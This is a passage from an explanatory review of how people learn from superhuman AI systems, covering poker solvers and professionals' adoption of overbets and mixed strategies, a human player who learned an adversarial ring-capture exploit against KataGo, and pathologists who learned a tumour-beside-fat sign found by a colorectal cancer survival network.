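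Bowling and colleagues used a faster version that resets negative totals to zero, so an action that once looked bad can return as soon as it does well. They applied it to two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes. The game has about 3 × 10^14 decision points, and the computation took 68.5 days on 200 computers. Even a perfect opponent could win only about a thousandth of a big blind per hand from the resulting strategy. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.) They call the game "essentially solved" because someone could play the perfect counter-strategy 12 hours a day for 70 years and still not show with confidence that the solution was imperfect.

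### From limit hold'em to six players

That result first appeared in January 2015. Players could also buy a solver that year. PioSOLVER had reached version 1.6 by October, according to its *UPI (Universal Poker Interface) documentation* (2015). The user enters each player's range of possible hands in a situation, and PioSOLVER computes how both should play from there. If the user misjudges the ranges, the answer may be wrong for the actual game.

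In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, which makes the game much larger. In January 2017, Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of the two-player version against four professionals. It finished $1,776,250 ahead in simulated money, according to Nautilus' *Computers Beat Humans at Poker. Next Up*. Tuomas Sandholm, who built it with Brown, told Fortune (2017) that he had given it a 50-50 chance of winning.

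Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm built at Facebook and Carnegie Mellon, followed in July 2019 and played six-player poker. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reports that Pluribus won money over 10,000 hands against professionals who had each won at least $1 million in tournaments.

Pluribus's developers designed it to beat strong humans over the long run rather than to play an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least a certain average result. With more players, this guarantee disappears. Facebook AI gives the example of players who each choose a place on a ring and want to be far from the others. Any equal spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, so players who each pick one independently probably won't end up equally spaced. Pluribus's unusual habits are therefore evidence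 of what works against strong players, but they lack the guarantee of a two-player equilibrium strategy.

### What changed players' minds

According to Brown, human players usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, but Libratus sometimes bet around 100 times the pot. An opponent holding the second-best possible hand could spend five minutes deciding whether to call. Strong players had avoided such overbets because they associated them with bad players who bet everything for no reason. Brown says that overbetting was one of the main things the professionals planned to adopt after the match, and that it has since become much more popular at high stakes.

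The small game shows why overbets can work. *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies* (Ganzfried and Yusuf, 2016) solves a version in which the bettor can bet up to 3 chips into the 1-chip pot. The bettor should bet all 3 with every best hand and with three quarters of the worst hands. The caller should then call only a quarter of the time, but each call costs more, and the bettor's average winnings rise from 0.75 to 0.875 chips. A large bet therefore suits a range of very strong and very weak hands with the right share of bluffs. The idea is easy to state and applies to many hands, but it is a new use of a familiar move rather than a new move.

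In a donk bet, a player who called a bet in one round bets first in the next, instead of waiting for the previous bettor to act. Carnegie Mellon University says most people avoid donk betting because they consider it weak. Pluribus did it far more often than professionals do, according to AFP's *AI program beats pros in six-player poker* (2019).

Players had long argued about limping, which means calling rather than raising as the first action of a hand. The solution to limit hold'em limps only 0.06% of the time, so the critics of limping were right about that game. But it folds fewer hands than most people do when the dealer raises, and it hardly ever makes the last permitted raise in the first round, which some strong players like to make. Bowling and colleagues made these comparisons with Bryce Paradis, a former professional. Identifying which parts of the solution would surprise players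 required someone who knew what they believed.

These lessons don't automatically carry over to other forms of poker. Ganzfried and Chiswick point out that Claudico, Libratus's predecessor, does sometimes limp in no-limit hold'em. Bowling and colleagues warn that a game can have several equilibria, so an unusual play in one solution may not be part of every good strategy.

### Copying a solver and learning its reasons

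Commercial solvers probably changed poker before Libratus did. Jason Les, one of the four professionals Libratus beat, said the game had become much tougher over the previous 20 months, according to Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI*. He credited PioSOLVER and another analysis program, PokerSnowie.

Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It* reports that professionals memorise a solver's recommendations for simple, common situations and look for broader lessons in how it plays in other situations. Liv Boeree, a former professional, says most players who refused to use solvers got left behind.

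Phil Galfond, who became a professional player before solvers existed, argues in *Don't Play Like a Solver (But Think Like a Solver)* that memorising solver strategies often fails. He gives an example of two very similar turn cards that call for completely different strategies, and nobody could remember every case like this. On the five of hearts, the solver bets a quarter of the pot 90% of the time. On the six, it bets three quarters of the pot 20% of the time.

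A solver's moves also depend on one another. It may bet a weak hand on the flop because that hand will make a good bluff if certain cards come later. A player who copies the flop bet but doesn't bluff when those cards come misses the part of the plan that made the bet worthwhile. Chess players have the same problem when they copy an engine's move without its follow-up.

Galfond advises players to work out why the solver prefers an action and build a simpler strategy from that reason. The simpler strategy may be slightly worse in theory but much better in practice, because the player can follow it through to the river. It also comes closer to concept transfer, because a reason, unlike most memorised percentages, can apply to a new hand.

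A solver gives frequencies and values for each hand but doesn't explain them, so the player has to guess the reasons. A plausible guess can be wrong, but the player could test it by predicting the solver's strategy in several new situations before looking at the answers.

### When to depart from the equilibrium

An equilibrium strategy protects a player against every opponent, but it doesn't win as much as possible from a weak one. Suppose the caller in the small game folds too much, calling only a quarter of the time. A bettor who keeps to the equilibrium still earns 0.75 chips per deal, while one who always bluffs earns 0.875. But if the caller notices and starts calling every bet, the second bettor's average drops to 0.50.

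Galfond considers it a massive mistake to stick to an imperfect copy of the equilibrium against a weaker opponent. The former professional Igor Kurganov told Scientific American that adjusting to an opponent's mistakes makes a player exploitable too, so he adjusts less against opponents who seem equally good or better. Galfond would still look for weaknesses in players of similar strength, but accepts that this is more debatable. Both approaches require players to know the equilibrium fairly well, since they can't tell that someone folds too often without knowing how often they should fold.

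*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes a program trained to make such adjustments. It takes previous hands into account and practises against a varied group of weak opponents. In two standard test games, it won more from weak players, including types it had not met in training, and did no worse against equilibrium players. A program can therefore learn when to adjust without giving up much safety, though the study did not involve people.

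These adjustments make it harder to measure what a professional has learned, because a player may know the solver's answer and deliberately choose something else. A test that counted every difference from the solver as an error would penalise good decisions, much as the chess study may have penalised good alternatives to AlphaZero's moves.

### Turning solutions into a rule

Some researchers have tried to condense solutions into rules that a person can use at the table. The usual starting point is the minimum defence frequency, which is how often a player must call to stop an opponent from profiting with every bluff. Let P be the pot, b the bet and α the chance of a call. A hopeless hand wins P when the caller folds and loses b when the caller calls, so a bluff earns

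(1 − α)P − αb.

This is zero when

α = P / (P + b).

α is 1/2 for a bet the size of the pot, as in the small game. It is 2/3 for a bet of half the pot and 1/4 for a bet of three times the pot.

The rule works badly when the bettor's range is much stronger. Suppose the bettor in the small game has the best hand 80% of the time. Even if the bettor bets every hand, only one bet in five is a bluff, and a call earns 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 chips. The caller should always fold, even though the minimum defence frequency is still 50% and folding lets the bettor profit from every bluff.

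Ganzfried and Chiswick looked for a simple correction based on range advantage: the chance that the bettor has the better hand, plus half the chance that the hands are equal. They generated 100,000 simplified games for each of three bet sizes, with random ranges from a ten-card deck. For each game they computed an equilibrium and recorded how often the caller should call. They then compared formulas for predicting that frequency, and recommended this one:

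calling frequency = the smaller of MDF and (MDF − 0.5 × range advantage + 0.25),

where MDF is the minimum defence frequency. Against a pot-sized bet and a range advantage of 0.8, a player should call 35% of the time instead of 50%.

They measured each formula by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between its predictions and the equilibrium frequencies. Its square root gives a typical error in percentage points, which is easier to interpret.

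| Formula | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum defence frequency | 0.0086 | 9.3 points |
| Recommended rule | 0.0032 | 5.7 points |
| Recommended rule, with a separate rule for range advantages above 0.75 | 0.0024 | 4.9 points |
| Best quadratic formula | 0.0015 | 3.8 points |

The recommended rule reduces squared error by 63% but typical error by only about 39%. Ganzfried and Chiswick preferred it to the more accurate formulas because people can remember it.

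The rule is an average over random ranges and can be far off in a particular case. When the bettor has the best hand 80% of the time and the worst hand otherwise, a player following the rule calls 35% of the time but should never call. Even with no chance of winning, the player calls a pot-sized bet 25% of the time. The separate rule for large range advantages fixes this last case by setting the calling frequency to 1 minus the range advantage.

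The simplified games also have only one round of betting and no raises. Ganzfried and Chiswick expect the rule to extend to real hold'em, but did not test it there or teach it to players. At the table, a player would have to estimate the range advantage, and an error in that estimate could cancel the improvement.

Ganzfried and Yusuf had earlier asked whether a person should learn rules at all. They found that a program could play new simplified poker games fairly well by looking up the most similar game in a small set of solved ones. A person might do the same from memory, but the researchers doubted this would count as understanding. They preferred decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions.

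### A decision tree for mixed strategies

In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) trained a decision tree for real no-limit hold'em on over 250 million decisions from a commercial solver. Each branching point uses up to five quantities, such as a hand's expected winnings, to divide the probability among the branches. Every path ends in a single action, such as calling. If 60% of the probability ends at calls and 40% at folds, the recommended strategy is to call 60% of the time.

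The path through the tree shows which quantities mattered, but may not explain why similar hands need different strategies. Wang and colleagues therefore also compare the hand with others in the same situation. In one example, the flop is 8-6-5 and a player facing a raise holds a ten and a nine. The solver never folds this hand, but it does fold a jack and a four. Both hands need a seven to make a straight, but the ten and nine would make the best possible hand, while the jack and four would make a lower straight. This comparison gives players a reason to consider how good a straight would be as well as their chance of completing it.

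The researchers tested the method on eight language model set-ups. Each model had to predict the solver's probabilities for a hand without having seen the solver's answer.

| What the model received | Average distance from the solver's strategy |
|---|---|
| The situation and the hand | 0.211 |
| The same, plus the solver-derived quantities | 0.256 |
| The same as the first row, plus the path through the tree | 0.173 |
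| A rule based on the tree and a contrast with other hands | 0.100 |

The full method reduced the distance, which is the average error in an action's probability, from about 21 to 10 percentage points. The models also identified the solver's most frequent action 76.1% of the time, up from 57.2%. The extra numbers alone made the predictions worse, which suggests the models needed help determining which ones mattered.

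Wang and colleagues describe the rules as understandable to people, but did not test them with people. One of the researchers works for GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker solvers, so a test by outsiders would be useful. The method also relies on the solver even after the rules have been learned. The tree's inputs include quantities calculated by the solver, and the program uses the solver's hidden answer for the test hand to choose suitable contrasts. A player at the table would have neither. The results therefore show that hints tailored to a hand help a language model with that hand, but not that anyone could learn the rules and use them without the solver.

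The researchers also measured how much the tree loses by being simple. In two complete situations on the river, a perfect opponent could gain about 0.35% of the pot against the tree with five quantities per branching point, compared with about 0.14% against a tree that could use all of them. They trained the trees on these same situations, so the losses might be larger elsewhere. Still, the small difference supports Galfond's view that a player can simplify a great deal without losing much.

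### Do players learn to randomise?

Mixed strategies are hard to learn from experience because an equilibrium provides little feedback. In the small game, a bettor who bluffs 80% of the time instead of 50% loses nothing as long as the caller keeps calling half the time. The mistake loses money only when the caller adjusts, and even then luck can hide the loss for a long time. A solver can give the player the right percentage, but the player still has to remember it and randomize their play to match it.

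*Blind Stealing* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2013) provides a good baseline from before solvers were common. The participants were 34 students with online poker experience and 42 without. Pairs played up to 200 hands of a simple game with one ace and three kings. In equilibrium, the first player bluffs with a king half the time, and the second player calls with a king three quarters of the time.

| | Bluffed with a king | Called with a king |
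|---|---|---|
| Experienced players | 65.6% | 74.3% |
| Inexperienced players | 69.0% | 78.5% |
| Equilibrium | 50.0% | 75.0% |

The experienced players' average calling rate was almost perfect only because their individual errors largely cancelled out. In the first 100 hands, 13 of the 34 called at rates significantly different from 75%, some too often and others too rarely. Chance alone would produce only one or two such players. More than half of the experienced players also bluffed at the wrong rate, and nearly all of these bluffed too often. The extra bluffs cost them almost nothing because their opponents called at about the equilibrium rate, but an opponent who noticed could have profited by always calling.

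Four of the 34 players showed a significant pattern in the order of their bluffs and folds, and four did in the order of their calls and folds, compared with one or two expected by chance. So most players' choices had no obvious pattern, but many bluffed or called at the wrong frequencies, which a solver could correct.

The experienced players were not professionals, and their advantage was mainly that they started ahead. Their bluffing rate hardly changed during the experiment, while that of the inexperienced players fell from 72.5% in the first half to 65.3% in the second, about the same as the experienced group. An earlier study, *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, tested world-class poker players in more abstract games and found little evidence that their experience helped them play the equilibrium. Van Essen and Wooders, by contrast, used familiar poker terms so that players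 could more easily apply what they knew.

Professionals have found ways to avoid relying on their own sense of randomness. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players* (2026) summarises one professional's checklist, which includes choosing a mix of actions and using a marker on a chip to decide between them. This can make the choice random, but the player still has to know how often to take each action. Darren Elias, a professional who played against Pluribus, told AFP that people try to use mixed strategies too, but that most can't do it randomly and consistently.

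The best available figures on recent play come from a poker coach who writes as freenachos and compared a solver with high-stakes regulars on GGPoker, each with at least 100,000 recorded hands. When these players bet between 80% and 100% of the pot on the river, the share of very strong hands in their range was 8.7 percentage points higher than in the solver's. They also folded more often than the solver against every bet size.

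So even experienced players at high stakes do not closely match the equilibrium, though they may still have learned it. If opponents bluff too rarely when they bet big, folding more often is the right response, as the small game shows. The figures also combine many players and situations, so they can't show whether any individual randomises well. The coach sells training and gives few details of the method, and there is no comparison with players who have not used a solver.

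Most of the evidence that professionals learned from solvers is therefore testimony. The accounts are credible because Brown, Les, Boeree and Galfond know the game well and describe similar changes, and their claims about bet sizes are specific enough to check. But no published study appears to compare professionals' hands from before and after 2015, or to test whether studying with a solver improves their decisions in new situations when they aren't using it.

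Hand records could settle part of this. Poker sites let players save their hands automatically, and Van Essen and Wooders collected such files from some of their participants. Researchers could use similar files to see whether players' bluffing and calling moved closer to equilibrium after they began using a solver, compared with players who didn't use one. Winnings would be a poor measure, because they might not rise if everyone improved.

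Testing players against a fixed opponent would avoid that problem. Bowling and colleagues let visitors to a website play against their solution to limit hold'em, and divided those who had played at least 500 hands into five groups by skill. The best group lost 0.087 big blinds per hand, and the weakest lost 0.225. Players could take the same test before and after studying with a solver for several months, as could a comparison group that spent the time on ordinary practice.

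## A human player who learned to beat superhuman Go programs

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, took the kind of test that poker lacks, playing against fixed programs that no professional could expect to beat. He studied games in which a specially trained program defeated KataGo, and then beat KataGo himself without a computer's help. He had learned about a weakness in the program, one that human beginners don't share.

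### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose to attack KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained their attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than through self-play, and it learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could find moves that exploited KataGo's particular mistakes. Because the attacker started from random play and would have lost every game against the finished KataGo, the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions and moved to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

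A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use, which worked only when KataGo used little or no tree search. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing too early and trained a second attacker over about a million games, compared with about 57 million for KataGo.

The table shows how the second attacker performed against ordinary KataGo. A "visit" is one step of the tree search, so the number of visits is roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that this version is superhuman above 128 visits.

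| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but very slowly. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The researchers gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move in each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

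The attacker is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked as a novice over more than 2,300 games on a public server. Its wins against KataGo therefore can't come from general skill.

### A ring of stones

Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A player can often save a group that is short of liberties by connecting it to a safe group or capturing some of the stones around it.

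The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker builds a small group that looks lost, and lets KataGo surround it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

KataGo has plenty of time to save the ring. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the attacker started on the small group at move 20 and began surrounding the ring at move 74, but KataGo could still have saved it until move 189. They think even someone with only a few months' experience might have found a saving move. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often lowers that estimate only one move before the capture.

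David Wu, KataGo's main developer, has suggested that the network misjudges rings because it has to pass information from stone to stone to judge whether a group is safe. Most groups branch like a tree, so the information eventually reaches an end. In a ring, it comes back to where it started. The network can't detect the repetition, so it counts the same liberties several times and rates the ring as very safe.

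To test the role of the ring, Wang and colleagues broke it by changing the colour of one stone. This didn't change who was winning or which moves were best, but it dramatically changed the evaluations of many versions of KataGo. So the ring shape causes the error, though the experiment can't confirm that double counting is the reason.

Self-play gave KataGo little chance to correct the mistake. Rings are rare in normal games, and both sides in self-play misjudge them in the same way. A program that wrongly rates a ring as safe has no reason to attack it, so its opponent rarely loses one and doesn't learn that rings can be captured. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, also suspect that self-play contributes to the problem, because an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage a program from exploring.

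In Kim's two circles, judging a ring correctly falls inside the human circle and outside the machine's. The new knowledge was that KataGo misjudges rings and that an opponent can bring one about in almost any game. Wang and colleagues did not know about the weakness before they trained the attacker, and they report that nobody knew it could be exploited consistently.

### Fourteen wins in fifteen games

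Pelrine was the Go expert on the research team. The Financial Times described him as one level below the top amateur ranking. After studying the attacker's game records, he played on the KGS Go server against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest program available there at the time. He won 14 of 15 games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* confirms that he had no computer help while playing.

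He then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. A professional with a nine-stone head start would almost certainly beat any opponent. He also beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

His win against KataGo at 100,000 visits followed the four steps. He had placed the inner group by move 36, and by move 95 he had arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move was to fill in the missing part of the ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. Throughout, he also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. Mezha quotes him as saying that learning the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult."

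This is strong evidence of transfer. Every game produced new positions, so Pelrine could not have won by repeating moves from the records. The idea also worked against other programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, and Wang and colleagues report that other people have used the attack to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and two more programs. They don't report how many attempts this took. By contrast, without further training, the attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, probably because it was still predicting KataGo's replies.

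The lack of a comparison group matters much less here than in the chess study, because strong players almost never beat these programs in ordinary play. Even if a player like Pelrine would normally win one game in ten, which is a very generous assumption, the chance of winning at least 14 out of 15 would be less than one in a trillion.

The result of the game also determined whether Pelrine had succeeded. He would have done badly on a test that compared his moves with KataGo's, as the chess study did with AlphaZero's, because the attack involves moves that KataGo rates as poor and positions that it evaluates as winning for itself. Such a test would also have missed the mistake in KataGo's play that he had learned to exploit.

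However, a win against KataGo shows knowledge of KataGo rather than of Go in general. The attack works only while the opponent keeps making the same mistake. Any competent amateur would capture the small group and win easily.

### Easy to learn, hard to find

The evidence that people can learn the attack comes mainly from Pelrine. As the study's analyst of the attacker's games, he had studied them far more closely than most players would, and he could discuss them with the people who had built the attacker. The other players also won, so he probably doesn't have a rare talent for this. But no published experiment has had a group of players study the attack and then try it, so nobody knows how strong a player must be to use it or how long it takes to learn.

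The pattern is also unusually simple. It combines surrounding and capturing, which beginners learn in their first lesson, and the ring is easy to see on the board. In the chess study, by contrast, the researchers could not say exactly what two positions with the same concept had in common. Pelrine's success is therefore weak evidence that people could learn such concepts.

Finding the pattern was much harder. As far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited this weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. The second attacker needed about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The researchers also wrote some simple attacks by hand, such as playing around the edge of the board or mirroring KataGo's moves, but none worked well once KataGo searched even a little. The human player started learning the attack only after another AI system had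 played a million games against a fixed copy of the program.

### Attempts to repair the programs

Wu began to repair KataGo in December 2022. He hand-picked positions with rings and started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from them. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a KataGo that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired versions. The retrained attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

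Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo that had received more of Wu's training, along with two other repairs. In one, they alternated between training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and training a new attacker to beat the result, for nine rounds. For the other, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network design was to blame. They trained new attackers against each program:

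| Program | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts and kinds of training, so the percentages can't show which repair is best. But all four won by capturing rings, and the one that beat the May 2024 version used only 9% as much computation as KataGo. The transformer's losses show that KataGo's type of network can't be the only cause.

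The repairs did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Another exploited a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't take back the stone it needs to, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, and it also became much less effective with more search.

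Over the nine rounds, the attackers varied the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside it. According to Tseng and colleagues, a person who can defend against one version can almost certainly defend against them all, and an amateur succeeds virtually every time by capturing the stones inside. KataGo, by contrast, seems to have learned individual cases without the general idea. It came to win over 95% of its games against each attacker it trained on, but then lost to variations that a person would barely notice.

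Pelrine tried the new attacks too, again without computer help during play. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 version at 512 visits with one kind of ring. With a larger ring, he beat it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The transformer was the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits. He managed the two-stone trick only when KataGo did not search, and failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. The repairs seem to have made the method less reliable than when it won nearly every time, but a skilled player can still win with it by persisting.

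One of these wins is especially good evidence that Pelrine understood the idea. Against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, his final threat to the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may have made KataGo less likely to search for the capture. The attacking program does not appear to use this tactic, so Pelrine seems to have added it to what he learned from the program.

### Where matters stood in 2026

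The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, and nobody appears to have published a controlled test of a later one. Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the best programs. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his explanation that researchers used a very weak program to find a bug, and people then learned to copy that program's strange, messy play, winning even after giving the AI nine stones. This closely matches Pelrine's earlier games, and Ke may have been describing those rather than new results, so his account is poor evidence that current versions remain as vulnerable.

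Shin Jinseo, the world's best player, needed a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, to beat KataGo by ordinary means in July 2026. Pelrine, an amateur, had beaten an earlier version after giving it nine stones. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours per game plus 30 seconds a move after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. He won the second game by avoiding risks and protecting his early lead.

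## Visual signs found by medical AI and learned by doctors

Neural networks have learned to predict things from medical images that specialists could not see there. Researchers then try to identify the visible sign behind the predictions and teach people to recognise it. Doctors can test the sign against patient outcomes such as survival, which don't depend on any program's output, much as a Go player can test an idea learned from a machine by winning games with it. Two studies that trained people this way concern bowel cancer and photographs of the eye.

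### A network trained on survival

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict survival from pathologists' microscope slides of stained tissue. The patients had stage II cancer, which has not reached the lymph nodes, or stage III, which has. Better predictions could help doctors decide on chemotherapy after surgery, especially at stage II, where only a small subset of patients benefit.

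The researchers developed the network on 3,652 cases from the Medical University of Graz. It received patches of tissue about half a millimetre across from in and around each tumour, along with the patient's outcome. Nobody marked which patches were important. The network gave each patient a risk score, and for every death from the cancer, training calculated

e^(score of the patient who died) / sum of e^(score) over all patients still being followed at that time.

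The sum includes the patient who died. If three patients all score 0, the fraction is 1/3. If the one who died scores 1 instead, the fraction rises to about 0.58. Training adjusts the network to make the product of these fractions as large as possible, so it learns to give higher scores to patients who die sooner.

On 1,239 new patients, the network's AUC was 0.70. This is roughly the chance that a patient who died of the cancer within five years had a higher score than one who didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. On 738 patients from later years, the AUC was 0.69. Adding the score to the usual clinical information raised the AUC by 0.055 in the first group and 0.038 in the second. The score therefore contained information that standard reports lacked, though the study did not compare it with pathologists' own predictions.

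### Tumour cells beside fat

Standard findings, such as how deep the tumour had grown and how abnormal its cells looked, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores. To find out what else explained the scores, Wulczyn and colleagues used a separate network, which measures how similar two images look, to sort the patches into 200 groups. They then measured how much of each group a patient's slides contained. The 200 groups explained 73% of the variation in scores in the first set of new patients and 80% in the second. Ten of the groups alone explained about 60%.

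Unlike concept vectors, which come from the activations of the network under study, these groups come from outside the network, so they may not match anything it computes. Pathologists can still look at the pictures in each group and describe them.

One group of patches, which the researchers named the tumour adipose feature (TAF), showed small clusters of moderately to very abnormal tumour cells next to fat. The network gave these patches an average score of 2.76, while no other group averaged more than 0.97. Patches where cancer had invaded blood or lymph vessels, a known danger sign, averaged 1.03. The amount of TAF predicted survival almost as well as the whole network did, with an AUC of 0.66 compared with 0.68 for the network.

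TAF predicted survival even when Wulczyn and colleagues looked only at tumours in the same depth category. This matters because a tumour that grows through the bowel wall reaches the fat outside it, so TAF could have been only a sign of depth, which doctors already record.

Five people sorted 200 patches into TAF and other tissue in a test of whether people could recognise TAF. Their accuracies ranged from 87% to 95.5%, and the three who were not pathologists did about as well as the two who were. The correct answers came from the computer's grouping, so the test showed that people could reproduce that grouping, but not that their judgements would be informative about patients.

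### Two pathologists at the microscope

That was the purpose of a follow-up study by L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*. Two pathologists who co-wrote it, with 8 and 12 years' experience, learned to recognise TAF by discussing example patches from Graz, studying TAF at several magnifications and practising on archived cases from their own hospital in Monza, Italy. Then they examined all the tumour slides from 258 patients with ordinary microscopes, without knowing the patients' outcomes, and rated TAF as absent, present in one place, present in several places, or widespread.

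The two pathologists chose the same category for 72% of patients, and agreed on whether TAF was widespread for 90%. Most tumours did not have widespread TAF, so they would have agreed on that question about 68% of the time by chance. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

(0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 on ordinary slides for invasion of blood or lymph vessels, which pathologists routinely report.

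After the pathologists settled their disagreements, their ratings predicted survival. The table gives hazard ratios adjusted for cancer stage, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 2 means patients in the group died at twice the rate of the comparison group.

| Comparison | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Several places or widespread, against one place or none | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |
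| Widespread, against none | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

The top row shows the main analysis planned in advance, and its result for deaths from the cancer was not statistically significant. Only 36 deaths were recorded as due to the cancer, so the intervals are wide. The extra risk came entirely from widespread TAF. After four years, 34 of the 63 patients with widespread TAF had died, compared with 60 of the other 195. Widespread TAF still predicted death from any cause (ratio 1.79) after further adjustment for age, tumour grade, vessel invasion and several other factors.

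This is good evidence of transfer. The pathologists applied the sign to new patients in another country without the network, and the study tested their ratings against patient survival. But only two pathologists learned the sign, both were closely involved in the research, and the study had no comparison group. Pathologists who had never heard of TAF might have picked out many of the same high-risk patients from their general impression of the slides. Asking several of them to try would show how much learning the sign added.

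### Pathologists had seen something similar

According to *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, pathologists in Augsburg found a very similar sign at the microscope and reported it in the same year as Wulczyn and colleagues. Their sign, SARIFA, requires tumour cells to touch fat directly, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. So although TAF was not part of routine practice, people could discover a similar sign without a neural network.

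*Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compared the tumour adipose feature (TAF), found by deep learning, with direct contact between tumour and fat cells, a sign observed by pathologists. Of 175 TAF patches published by Wulczyn and colleagues, 67% showed direct contact, including all 25 of the most typical ones. In the rest, other tissue or mucus often separated the tumour from the fat, and some contained only cells that looked like cancer. None of 125 patches without TAF showed direct contact.

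The researchers then looked at 138 tumours without direct contact and found TAF in 45 of them. Survival among those patients was not significantly shorter than among the others. This suggests that contact matters more than nearness, although the numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect of nearness. If contact does matter more, the pathologists' definition improves on the network's grouping, which mixed the informative cases with others that only looked similar.

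There is now much more evidence for direct contact than for TAF. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) combined seven groups of patients, totalling 5,932 people. Those with direct contact died of the cancer at 1.77 times the rate of those without it (confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01). All the studies were retrospective, and the Augsburg group took part in at least four of the six that supplied data. A single point of contact is enough for a positive result, whereas L'Imperio and colleagues found no extra risk when TAF was present in only one place. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because that category had only 26 patients and some of them may not have had direct contact.

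A different survival network also gives high scores to tumours touching fat. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined its scores for more than 4,000 patients in Germany, Australia and the United States. Tumours in direct contact with fat had higher scores in both of the patient groups where pathologists had systematically recorded this contact. The sign is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to the network from Graz.

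### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

Eye doctors look for disease in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A network trained on about 1.8 million of these photographs could also identify a patient's sex, with an AUC of 0.97, though doctors had had no reason to think the photographs revealed it. Another network was right 86.5% of the time on photographs from the database it had learned from and 78.6% of the time on photographs from elsewhere, according to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. The skill has little practical use, since doctors already know their patients' sex. But it is a good test of teaching, because learners start with no ability and the correct answers are already recorded.

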